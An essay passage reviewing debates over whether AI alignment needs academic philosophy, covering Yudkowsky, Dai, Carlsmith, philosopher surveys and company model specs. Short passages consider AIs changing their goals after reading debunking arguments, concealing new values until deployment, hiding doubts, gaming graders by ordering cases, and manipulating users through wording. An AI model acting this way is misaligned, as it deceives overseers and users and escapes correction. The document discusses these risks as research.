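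Yudkowsky answered the list in order and stopped just before this item. He did answer a related complaint, that his CEV paper conflated two kinds of extrapolation. One corrects a person's mistake about the means to a fixed end, as with Fred, who wants box A because he wrongly thinks it holds the diamond. In the other, a person's ends change after long reflection. Yudkowsky said he had drawn this distinction in 2001 and left it out of the paper on purpose, partly because people he introduced to it started making mistakes. Muehlhauser's example therefore showed that the distinction was useful, but not that Yudkowsky needed philosophers to find it.

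Yudkowsky also gave no answer on Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist who had been scanning people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one person or, in the other version, push a man off a footbridge into its path. Greene argued that the feeling against pushing comes largely from an emotional reaction to hands-on harm, and that we should therefore trust it less. Muehlhauser said Greene was "quite literally decoding the algorithms" behind moral judgement, which is very nearly what Yudkowsky had asked for. When Muehlhauser asked how such work differed from dissolving a question, Yudkowsky replied with questions about another philosopher on the list. A brain scan can't show that emotional reactions to hands-on harm are a bad guide to right and wrong, but Yudkowsky's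 own method can't show that either.

Yudkowsky responded to the claim that Judea Pearl had used earlier philosophy in his work on causation. He said that Pearl was a mathematician and AI researcher, and that most philosophers at the time, as he remembered it, were calling causality an illusion produced by correlation. A commenter corrected him by pointing out that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had developed the counterfactual approach, on which, roughly, a spark caused a fire if the fire would not have happened without it. James Woodward had also done work very similar to Pearl's from inside a philosophy department, and the commenter recalled that Pearl cites all three. Yudkowsky conceded the point.

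This concession is awkward for Yudkowsky, who had called possible worlds a black box in *Against Modal Logics*. Lewis and Stalnaker explained "there would have been no fire" by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which there was no spark. He could fairly reply that Pearl supplied the missing procedure. In Pearl's models, a program can set the variable for the spark to "off", leave the other equations alone and compute what follows. The philosophers had a partial answer to the right question, and Pearl, who had a background in computing, made it usable.

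On Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for formal languages, Muehlhauser noted that philosophers had recently ranked one of Tarski's papers on truth fourth among the most important philosophy papers of the twentieth century. Yudkowsky replied that he knew Tarski as a mathematician, and that a student who will meet Tarski in mathematics doesn't need to study philosophy as well. Muehlhauser also expected deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden, to help constrain machines with limited autonomy, such as battlefield robots. Yudkowsky called it useless for anything in real life or AI. Another commenter pointed out that engineers use related modal logics to check hardware and software for errors. That is a good defence of modal logic, but developers today mostly shape the conduct of AI systems by training them, so Yudkowsky has been closer to right about deontic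 logic.

### Where the good work gets filed

Several readers noticed that Yudkowsky credited good philosophical work to other fields or treated it as an exception. He counted Tarski as mathematics and Pearl as AI. He considered Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* good philosophy, but the work of an AI researcher from outside the field, although Drescher had studied under the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett himself was a known exception. Nick Bostrom was a professional philosopher, but Yudkowsky described reading him as a triumph of the rule "Read the most famous transhumanists". One commenter accused Yudkowsky of drawing lines around what he didn't like and calling everything inside them philosophy.

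The accusation is fair if the claim is that philosophers produce nothing useful, because no example could count against that claim if every success is reclassified as something other than philosophy. Yudkowsky had a better claim available, about where a student should spend the next thousand hours. If a student can learn Tarski's work from a logic textbook, it doesn't matter who employed him. Another commenter argued that LessWrong had already picked up the best of philosophy, so learning more mathematics would now be more useful than searching philosophy for more ideas. Muehlhauser largely agreed. But this argument fails for reflective equilibrium, because no mathematics or AI course covers the objections to that method.

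Yudkowsky also conceded that philosophers had done "genuinely interesting work" on anthropics, which studies what you can infer from the fact that you exist when and where you do. One example is the doomsday argument, which says that if humanity had an enormous future, you would be surprisingly early among all the people who will ever live, so you should lower your estimate of how long humanity will last.

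The other was Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box. It has also put $1 million in an opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Yet the money is already in place when you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. The puzzle matters to AI designers because other agents may be able to predict a program by reading its code. Yudkowsky added that LessWrong had got further than the philosophers, who couldn't solve such problems or tell good work in their field from bad.

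### Do philosophers reason better than other people?

Muehlhauser later looked for evidence on that last charge. In *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't* (2012), he argued that scientists can get by while being fairly irrational, because enough experiments will correct them. Philosophers rarely get such evidence, so they need to reason unusually well, and he doubted that they do.

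Muehlhauser used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people want to say 10. In a 2010 internet survey by Jonathan Livengood and colleagues, people with graduate-level training in philosophy averaged 1.32 out of 3. Muehlhauser compared this with averages of 1.23 for Florida judges, 1.53 for people watching fireworks by the Charles River, 2.18 for students at MIT and 2.69 for a LessWrong meetup.

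A reader replied that the survey contained its own comparison groups and that they reversed the result. Respondents with an undergraduate education averaged 0.65, and those with a graduate or professional education averaged 0.82. Those with philosophical training did significantly better than the rest, even after the researchers controlled for education. The test's developer had found an average of 1.24 in his own university samples, so the two studies evidently differed in whom they tested or how, and their scores aren't directly comparable. Muehlhauser didn't say how many people were at the meetup. They had chosen to attend a club for people interested in reasoning and could well have seen the puzzles before.

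So the test is mild evidence in favor of philosophers. But it can't show whether philosophy teaches people to distrust tempting answers or attracts people who already do, and a puzzle with a known answer is very different from a dispute about what matters morally.

The evidence on moral judgement is worse for philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases, and varied which case came first. The order shouldn't matter, but it shifted all the groups' answers by similar amounts. In the trolley pair, people who read the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, mostly because they judged the switch case differently. The trolley case that philosophers read first also affected their later answers about the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing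 someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

Perhaps the philosophers had answered too quickly, or weren't experts on those particular cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested both excuses on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case. Everyone rated two trolley cases and then made two choices between a certain rescue and a gamble. One choice was about a nuclear meltdown, and the other was about a disease expected to kill 800 people, with these options:

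- Program A saves 200 people for certain.
- Program B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody.

Both programs save 200 people on average (1/4 × 800 = 200). People tend to prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as people saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The philosophers were as prone to this as the other academics, and as prone to order effects. The delay didn't help, nor did having a stable opinion beforehand, knowing the problems, or claiming expertise on the issue. According to a guest post at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed these findings.

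Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that such judgements may not be stable enough to support philosophical theories. That is a serious problem for an argument whose main premise is that pushing the man *feels* worse than flipping the switch, but less so for one that has been through years of published objections, because the experiments measured ratings given within minutes. The effect on principles was also inconsistent. In the 2012 study, philosophers showed it for double effect but not for the difference between acts and omissions, while the other academics showed the opposite pattern.

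These results don't favour the LessWrong programme either. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised the original version of the 800-lives problem, and philosophers who already knew about such framing effects showed them as strongly as anyone. That is discouraging for a plan to improve philosophers by teaching them Kahneman. Muehlhauser had partly expected this. In the same 2012 post, he warned that a class on biases may only give people more ways to attack views they dislike, and he wanted training in habits instead. CEV would face the problem too, because it starts from what people judge and want. Wei Dai had suggested that a person might reach different moral conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order, and these results are a small, measured case of something similar. Moreover, one of the two researchers is a philosopher, and Muehlhauser had put their work on his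 2011 list as something useful that philosophy had produced.

### What philosophers disagree about

Muehlhauser's other evidence was a 2009 survey in which philosophers split 25–24–18 between three families of moral theory. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, reported a larger 2020 round of the survey. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The figures below count everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and people could choose more than one.

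| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Metaethics | moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Trolley, switch | switch 63%, don't switch 13% |
| Trolley, footbridge | don't push 56%, push 22% |
| Zombies | conceivable but impossible 37%, possible 24%, inconceivable 16% |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes 39%, one box 31% |

Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and consequentialism from outcomes. If only one of these theories is correct, at least six in ten philosophers don't hold it, however carefully they have thought about the question. A philosopher's recommendation is therefore not a good enough reason to adopt a moral theory. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer their survey results as a guide to it.

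The survey is much less informative about the arguments. It covered questions that philosophers still dispute and that fit a multiple-choice format, so it leaves out nearly everything they agree on, such as the wrongness of slavery. The three theories also aren't strict rivals, and about 15% of respondents combined them. Respondents agreed more on the two trolley cases, where someone has to choose what to do, than on the theories meant to explain the answers. A designer could learn from this not to build a single theory into a machine, and to expect less disagreement about particular acts than about the reasons for them.

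The survey also gives some weak support to Muehlhauser's point about Quine. LessWrong writers mostly take one box in Newcomb's problem, while most philosophers who choose a side take two. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, lists the groups of philosophers who favored one box. Those who identified with Quine were among them, by 33 to 22, though with only 55 people this could be chance.

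### If a machine reads the debunking arguments

Little of this work had alignment in view. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, start from a debate in metaethics and ask what it means for someone designing an AI. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats moral beliefs in the same way:

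1. Natural selection shaped some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, whether or not it matches any moral truth.
3. So we aren't justified in holding the values it shaped.

Some debunking arguments target a single kind of value, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for our own species, while others target all of morality. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether any of them work, and some object that the reasoning would also debunk far too many of our other beliefs. For Dale and Saad, the arguments matter even if they are unsound, as long as they should change how confident we are in our values or a capable AI might act on the arguments.

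If the most sweeping version were right, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values to give a machine, and the alignment problem would have no solution. Telling the machine to "do whatever the true moral theory says" wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. But they consider the sweeping versions the least plausible, and the narrower ones have more practical consequences. For example, designers who plan to combine everyone's preferences might leave out digital minds because it seems obvious that those don't count. If that intuition comes only from the kinds of partner our ancestors could cooperate with, it is a poor reason to exclude digital minds.

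Yudkowsky identifies "right" with a computation that evolution put in human heads, so his theory has no separate moral truth for evolution to have missed. Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary evidence can still count against moral beliefs on theories of this general type. Their example is someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong. If that person would drop the belief after learning the facts and thinking them over, then evidence about its evolutionary origins is evidence against it on the theory's own terms. An AI carrying out CEV would have to work out which of our values would survive our learning where they came from.

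Their most practical argument concerns an AI that already has the right values. Suppose its developers train it without showing it a debunking argument. Once deployed, it reads one on the internet, finds it convincing and changes its goals. Filtering the training data is unlikely to prevent this, because the premises are scattered through ordinary writing about biology and knowledge, and an AI that noticed the gap might conclude that someone was hiding a good reason to change its values. Training it to accept every such argument would be worse. Developers could instead train it to accept only the good ones, but it might apply them too broadly. After correctly giving up a prejudice because it came from tribal instincts, it might stop treating friends and family as important for the same reason. It might also come to a new moral view during training and conceal it until deployment.

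The paper reports no experiments, so these failures are predictions. A careful developer would test a system on unfamiliar inputs even without having heard of evolutionary debunking. But the paper suggests a more specific test, which is to give the system a range of arguments for abandoning its values before release and see which ones persuade it. To grade this test, someone has to decide which arguments *should* persuade it, and explain why debunking prejudice succeeds but debunking friendship fails. Dale and Saad favour handling the uncertainty with a parliament of rival moral views. The designers would still have to decide which views to include and how many seats to give each. The arguments they would need for that are in the moral philosophy that Muehlhauser, in his curriculum, advised them to read less of.

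## Did the LessWrong writers do better by doing the philosophy themselves?

Yudkowsky didn't plan to wait for academic philosophers to settle such questions. In a video from about 2011, he said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that his institute would do it. The institute had first tried to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, assuming that a smarter mind would be more moral, but had turned to alignment around 2003. For roughly the next decade, its researchers expected that they, or a similar team, would work out the necessary philosophy and then build the AI.

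### What MIRI meant to build

MIRI had in mind what alignment researchers call a sovereign, an AI that acts according to its own account of what is valuable and doesn't wait for instructions. Yudkowsky proposed CEV as that account. A sovereign could become more powerful than any government, so people might never be able to undo a mistake in its idea of "right". Wei Dai at first described MIRI's plan as one for an AI that would take over the world, and changed the wording to "world-altering" after other members objected.

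MIRI backed away from the plan in steps. In 2013 it rewrote its bylaws so that it would build such an AI only if that proved necessary. From about 2015 its writers discussed task AIs, which would do one limited job. The job had to be big enough to keep everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and one suggestion was to enforce a worldwide ban. An AI that enforces a ban doesn't need to know whether liberty matters more than equality, so most ethical questions could wait. Dai replies that even a task AI needs a sound decision theory, so some philosophy would still have to come first. Dai also doubts that a suitable task exists. For example, if an AI destroyed all the chips used to train AI, companies would start making new ones the next day.

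At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders reported that their most promising research had largely failed. By January 2024 they ranked policy and public communication above research and were calling for an international halt. They changed course mainly because the technical side of alignment looked too hard. Nobody built an AI on Yudkowsky's metaethics, so MIRI's retreat is very weak evidence about whether his philosophy was good enough.

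### The record of earlier attempts

Dai had been arguing against the plan since 2004, and in 2013 made a case that didn't depend on finding any particular mistake. Dai used what LessWrong writers call the outside view, which means estimating your chance of success from the record of similar attempts, not from how good your own plan looks to you. Dai wrote that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have solved virtually no important problem so completely that they agree on the last word. The design of a Friendly AI contains many philosophical assumptions, some of which its builders won't notice they are making, and a sovereign would make those assumptions permanent. A small team would therefore have to completely solve many philosophical problems at once, although the whole profession had hardly ever solved one that well.

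The more assumptions a design rests on, the less likely it is that all of them are correct. For example, if a design rests on ten independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real assumptions would overlap, and not every error would be fatal, but the team would still need to be far more reliable than anyone usually is in philosophy.

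A reader objected that philosophy's record looks bad because problems become part of the sciences once they are solved. Dai answered that solutions to those problems could generally be verified by checking a proof or running an experiment, and that the problems in Friendly AI don't look like that.

Yudkowsky thought the true answers to hard philosophical problems would fit on a page once somebody cleared up the confusion. Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find, since the answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, fits in a single bit. Yudkowsky also thought he could infer little about his own chances from philosophers' failure to agree about free will, because they worked so differently from him, though he said a failure by Gary Drescher would have worried him.

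This reply has some force, because a new method can succeed where older ones failed. But Dai had counterexamples from Yudkowsky's own side. Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical theory of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express) both looked like final answers until people found gaps in them. The flaw that Thomas Cederborg noticed in a version of CEV is another case. Dai told Yudkowsky that the danger was that he might get the answers wrong and believe they were right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

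One researcher connected with MIRI disagreed with both of them, arguing that builders might not need to solve these problems if they could make an AI that leaves people in control and free to keep thinking. Dai asked what "in control" means once an AI influences which options people see and choose, and that has since become one of the central questions.

### A reactor with no physicists

In 2025 Dai widened the complaint from MIRI to the whole alignment field, and listed three beliefs that Yudkowsky had left behind in it:

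- The main plan should be to build a Friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one.
- Metaethics is solved. Questions about values are still open but can wait, while decision theory can't.
- Academic philosophers are bad at their jobs, as their disagreements and confusions show, but the problems aren't really that hard, so alignment researchers can solve them in the course of building the AI.

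Yudkowsky himself now campaigns against the race, and Dai wanted the community to correct the other two beliefs as well. Dai admitted benefiting from them, because they made Dai's existing interest in decision theory look centrally important. Dai thought this might be why Dai hadn't argued against them hard enough.

Dai agrees that academic philosophy has faults, but thinks philosophical problems are also hard. If they are, we would expect the disagreement that LessWrong writers took as a sign of incompetence. On this view, the shortage of competent philosophers is another sign that humanity isn't ready for advanced AI, and it doesn't justify improvising. Dai compared AI companies to a firm that builds a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists, and knew of only one professional philosopher employed at any AI company, Amanda Askell at Anthropic.

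The case for delay also depends on people using the extra time well. Dai concedes that there is no obvious way to make people better at philosophy. A ten-year pause might not produce agreement on questions that have stayed open for centuries, but it would at least postpone the point at which a wrong answer becomes permanent.

### Amateur ciphers

Wei Dai (2025), in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, illustrated the worry with a story from his internship in a software company's cryptography department. A colleague elsewhere in the company had invented a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure whose output is supposed to look random to anyone without the secret key. The colleague wanted to use it in a product, against the standard advice to choose a published algorithm that experts have spent years trying to break. Dai had no experience of attacking such systems, but he soon found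 a way to predict the output, and the colleague gave up. Cryptographers see this so often that "don't roll your own crypto" has become a standard rule in their field.

Philosophers can rarely end an argument that way. They can show that a theory has an ugly implication, but its defender can accept the implication, so an overconfident philosopher may never find out. Dai adds in a footnote that people should keep inventing metaethical theories, just as cryptographers keep inventing ciphers, but shouldn't build anything highly consequential that depends on a theory until others have reviewed it at length and agreed that it is probably right.

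In the comments, Dai described how a design can fail. If the builders align an AI with human values and moral realism is true, they have given it the wrong target, because it should have been looking for the moral truth. But if they build it to find and obey the moral truth and there isn't any, that would be disastrous too. They might instead assume noncognitivism, the view that moral claims don't state facts. Dai takes this to imply that people can't be mistaken about their values, so the builders would see no reason for an AI to help people think about them. Many noncognitivists would reject that implication, because they have developed accounts of moral error. Dai's practical concern doesn't depend on it, though, because Dai suspects that many alignment researchers who hold no theory at all also ignore how people should reflect on their values.

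Dai's advice is to explain, for each metaethical position that people seriously hold, why the design would still turn out acceptably. An earlier post of Dai's, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), supplies a list to work through:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced civilisations discover them and come to share them.
2. There are such facts, but only part of each mind responds to them.
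3. There are no such facts, but there is a correct way to turn a muddle of drives and intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There is no correct way, but each person's reflection does settle down somewhere.
5. Reflection doesn't settle, and where it leads depends on accidents such as the order in which you hear the arguments.
6. There are no facts even about what is rational.

CEV does reasonably well on some of these. If the first is true, people who knew more might find the moral facts, and the AI would act on them. If the fourth is true, each person has something definite to extrapolate, though different people's results may conflict. If the fifth is true, there is no stable result, and the most the AI can do under CEV is detect this and hold back. Yudkowsky included that precaution, so his proposal depends less on his metaethics than Dai's criticism might suggest. It still depends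 on the programmers choosing a good way to extrapolate, and nobody has shown how to check that choice.

### What the critics of Dai's view said

A commenter asked what the cryptography rule could mean in a field with no safe alternative. A programmer who doesn't invent a cipher can download a tested one, but every well-known metaethical theory faces serious objections. Dai had already granted this, and replied that the analogy is about how easily people in both fields become overconfident. The analogy still supports that warning, but a builder who follows the rule and doesn't invent a theory has nothing to use instead. The rule then becomes an argument for designs that work under many theories or, if those prove impossible, for not building the AI.

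Another critic, on the Alignment Forum, argued partly as a devil's advocate that this gives no reason to single out MIRI. The critic said that any project that builds a superintelligence, including a bureaucratic international one, will have to make philosophical assumptions, and that if it waits for a global consensus, somebody else will build one first. This seems right if nobody can stop the race. Dai wants to stop it, so Dai and the critic disagree less about philosophy than about whether governments could enforce a pause.

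Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, rejected Dai's diagnosis. Kosoy said that philosophers had lacked the tools that theoretical computer science now supplies, and weren't exceptionally bad at their jobs. Kosoy thinks there might be a fairly simple theory of what it is for any agent to have preferences, but doesn't expect one of what humans want. Kosoy compared this to geology, where general laws describe how continents form but no simple formula gives the shape of Africa. Kosoy also warned against scepticism so thorough that people reject every new idea before anyone can develop it. An opponent replied that formalising an ethical problem leaves out whatever made people care about it, so choosing the formalism amounts to choosing the answer. Work on causation supports Kosoy's view, since Pearl's mathematics did improve on what philosophers had. Ethics may be harder to treat mathematically,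 because people who dispute a definition of "preference" often disagree about which preferences should count.

A commenter who largely agreed with Dai still thought academic philosophers were poorly placed to help, because they publish slowly and earn prestige for other things. He thought it would be easier to teach philosophy to quick, able alignment researchers than to persuade established philosophers to change subject. That may be good advice about recruitment, but the problems could still be hard even if he is right.

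The last objection was to Dai's standard that nobody should build a theory into an AI while most professional philosophers reject it. A reader asked why anyone should defer to a majority, given that most people believe in God and most LessWrong readers don't. The same reader gave the best answer, which is that being confident that others are wrong is different from being confident that you are right. Someone could therefore reasonably reject every theory in the journals without being justified in building their own into an AI.

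### Extending our concepts to new cases

In January 2026 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that some philosophy is unavoidable even for people who never want to build a sovereign. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* starts from a familiar problem in machine learning, which is that AI systems encounter cases outside the range they were trained on. Philosophers face a similar problem when they work out how a concept such as knowledge or honesty, which people apply easily in ordinary life, applies to strange examples. AIs will face many strange examples, and Carlsmith wants them to extend our concepts in ways that we would endorse on reflection.

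He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no correct way. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may depend on how a particular tradition refines its ideas, and people can care about having those ideas refined their way without being able to describe that way. If so, teaching an AI ethics is more like bringing somebody up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

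Carlsmith also thinks that alignment writers have exaggerated how much philosophy they need. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory to know that it shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself onto somebody else's servers. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disastrous results. He fears errors that would send civilisation permanently down the wrong path, and his main example is manipulation. A superintelligent AI could predict how you would respond to each way of putting a question, so if it asked you which ways count as manipulative, its choice of wording might decide your answer. This is Dai's 2013 question about what it means to stay in control, which the AI can't settle here simply by asking you.

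Carlsmith argues that advanced AIs will probably be *able* to reason as thoughtful people do, so the harder task is getting them to do it. He proposes training them on excellent examples, especially ones where someone applies a principle to a real case, and studying how they behave when they reflect on their own values.

The most critical reply came from Dai, who doubted that human graders could stay reliable while a far more capable system was learning to satisfy them. Dai added that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people contradict each other so much. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or reproduce the full range of conflicting traditions, and Dai found neither acceptable. Carlsmith sees the problem of whose philosophy to copy but sets it aside as a version of the question "aligned to whom?", although a company that trains a model has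 to answer both questions.

### What the companies do

By 2026, the comparison with a reactor built without physicists was too harsh. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists Askell, Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, with Harvey Lederman joining to work on alignment and character. Google DeepMind has Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas. In the comments, the philosopher Samuel Elgin describes consulting for AI firms. He gives a system a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and writes a report on how well it reasoned.

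OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" about ChatGPT's rules, according to Moneywise's *Don't learn to code! AI will take your job*. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that he claimed OpenAI *employed* them, which is much less likely. It also mentions a suspicion that the hiring is "ethics-washing". Data on how often a philosopher's objection has changed or delayed a model would be better evidence about this than a list of names, but the companies don't publish it.

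The companies have also written down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic declines to choose a metaethical theory in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It uses words such as "good" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct theory gives them, on the grounds that people can be good without first settling the question. This written policy is close to what Dai recommends, but training may still unintentionally push a model towards one view.

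OpenAI relies more on instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind the company's public rules and says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. In October OpenAI reorganised the rules around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care.

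Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that reads almost like an answer to CEV. Under the passage's rules, a model may consider what a user would want after learning more, and may point out that the user is likely to regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond, an AI carrying out CEV would act on Fred's better-informed wish for box B, while a model following OpenAI's rules would tell him where the diamond is and let him choose.

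This removes the need for a complete theory of value, but somebody at OpenAI still has to make ethical decisions, such as what counts as harm and where a user's freedom ends. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A moral philosopher might have been most useful in those cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, a difference much like the one between deontologists and virtue ethicists.

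### Could an AI do the philosophy?

Some researchers hope to hand the philosophy over to AI. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, a forum post, argues that if an AI tries to do what you want and is at least as good at metaethics as you are, you can tell it to do the thinking you would have done. Nobody would then have to solve metaethics first. The conclusion follows, but to use it you need a way to tell whether the AI is that good at metaethics.

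AI systems now find new mathematical proofs, and when a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so you needn't trust the system that produced it. Dai had long expected AI to help least and last with subjects like moral philosophy, because nobody understands precisely what it means to do them well. A computer could confirm that an ethical conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers' disagreements are mostly about the premises. Carlsmith accepts that ethics lacks even the delayed feedback that forecasters get when the predicted date arrives.

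That leaves human judgement as the standard, and professional philosophers' judgements shift with the order in which they read two cases. An AI that learns from such judgements could learn to present its cases in whichever order wins approval. Developers could reduce this effect by showing each grader the cases in random order, but they can correct only for biases they know about.

Dai has since raised a more basic problem. Training an AI to be obedient may make it a worse philosopher. Since nobody has settled metaethics, a competent thinker should give some weight to moral realism. But if there are moral truths, they might conflict with what humans want, so an AI that reasons well can't be certain that it ought to serve us. Training that rewards certainty about this could teach it to avoid the subject, to adopt whichever metaethical theory makes obedience look safest, or to hide its doubts.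 One reply is to have one system do philosophical research without acting on it and a separate tool follow instructions. Dai's argument applies less to that arrangement, because the system with the doubts can't act on them. People would still have to read the research and decide whether to believe it.
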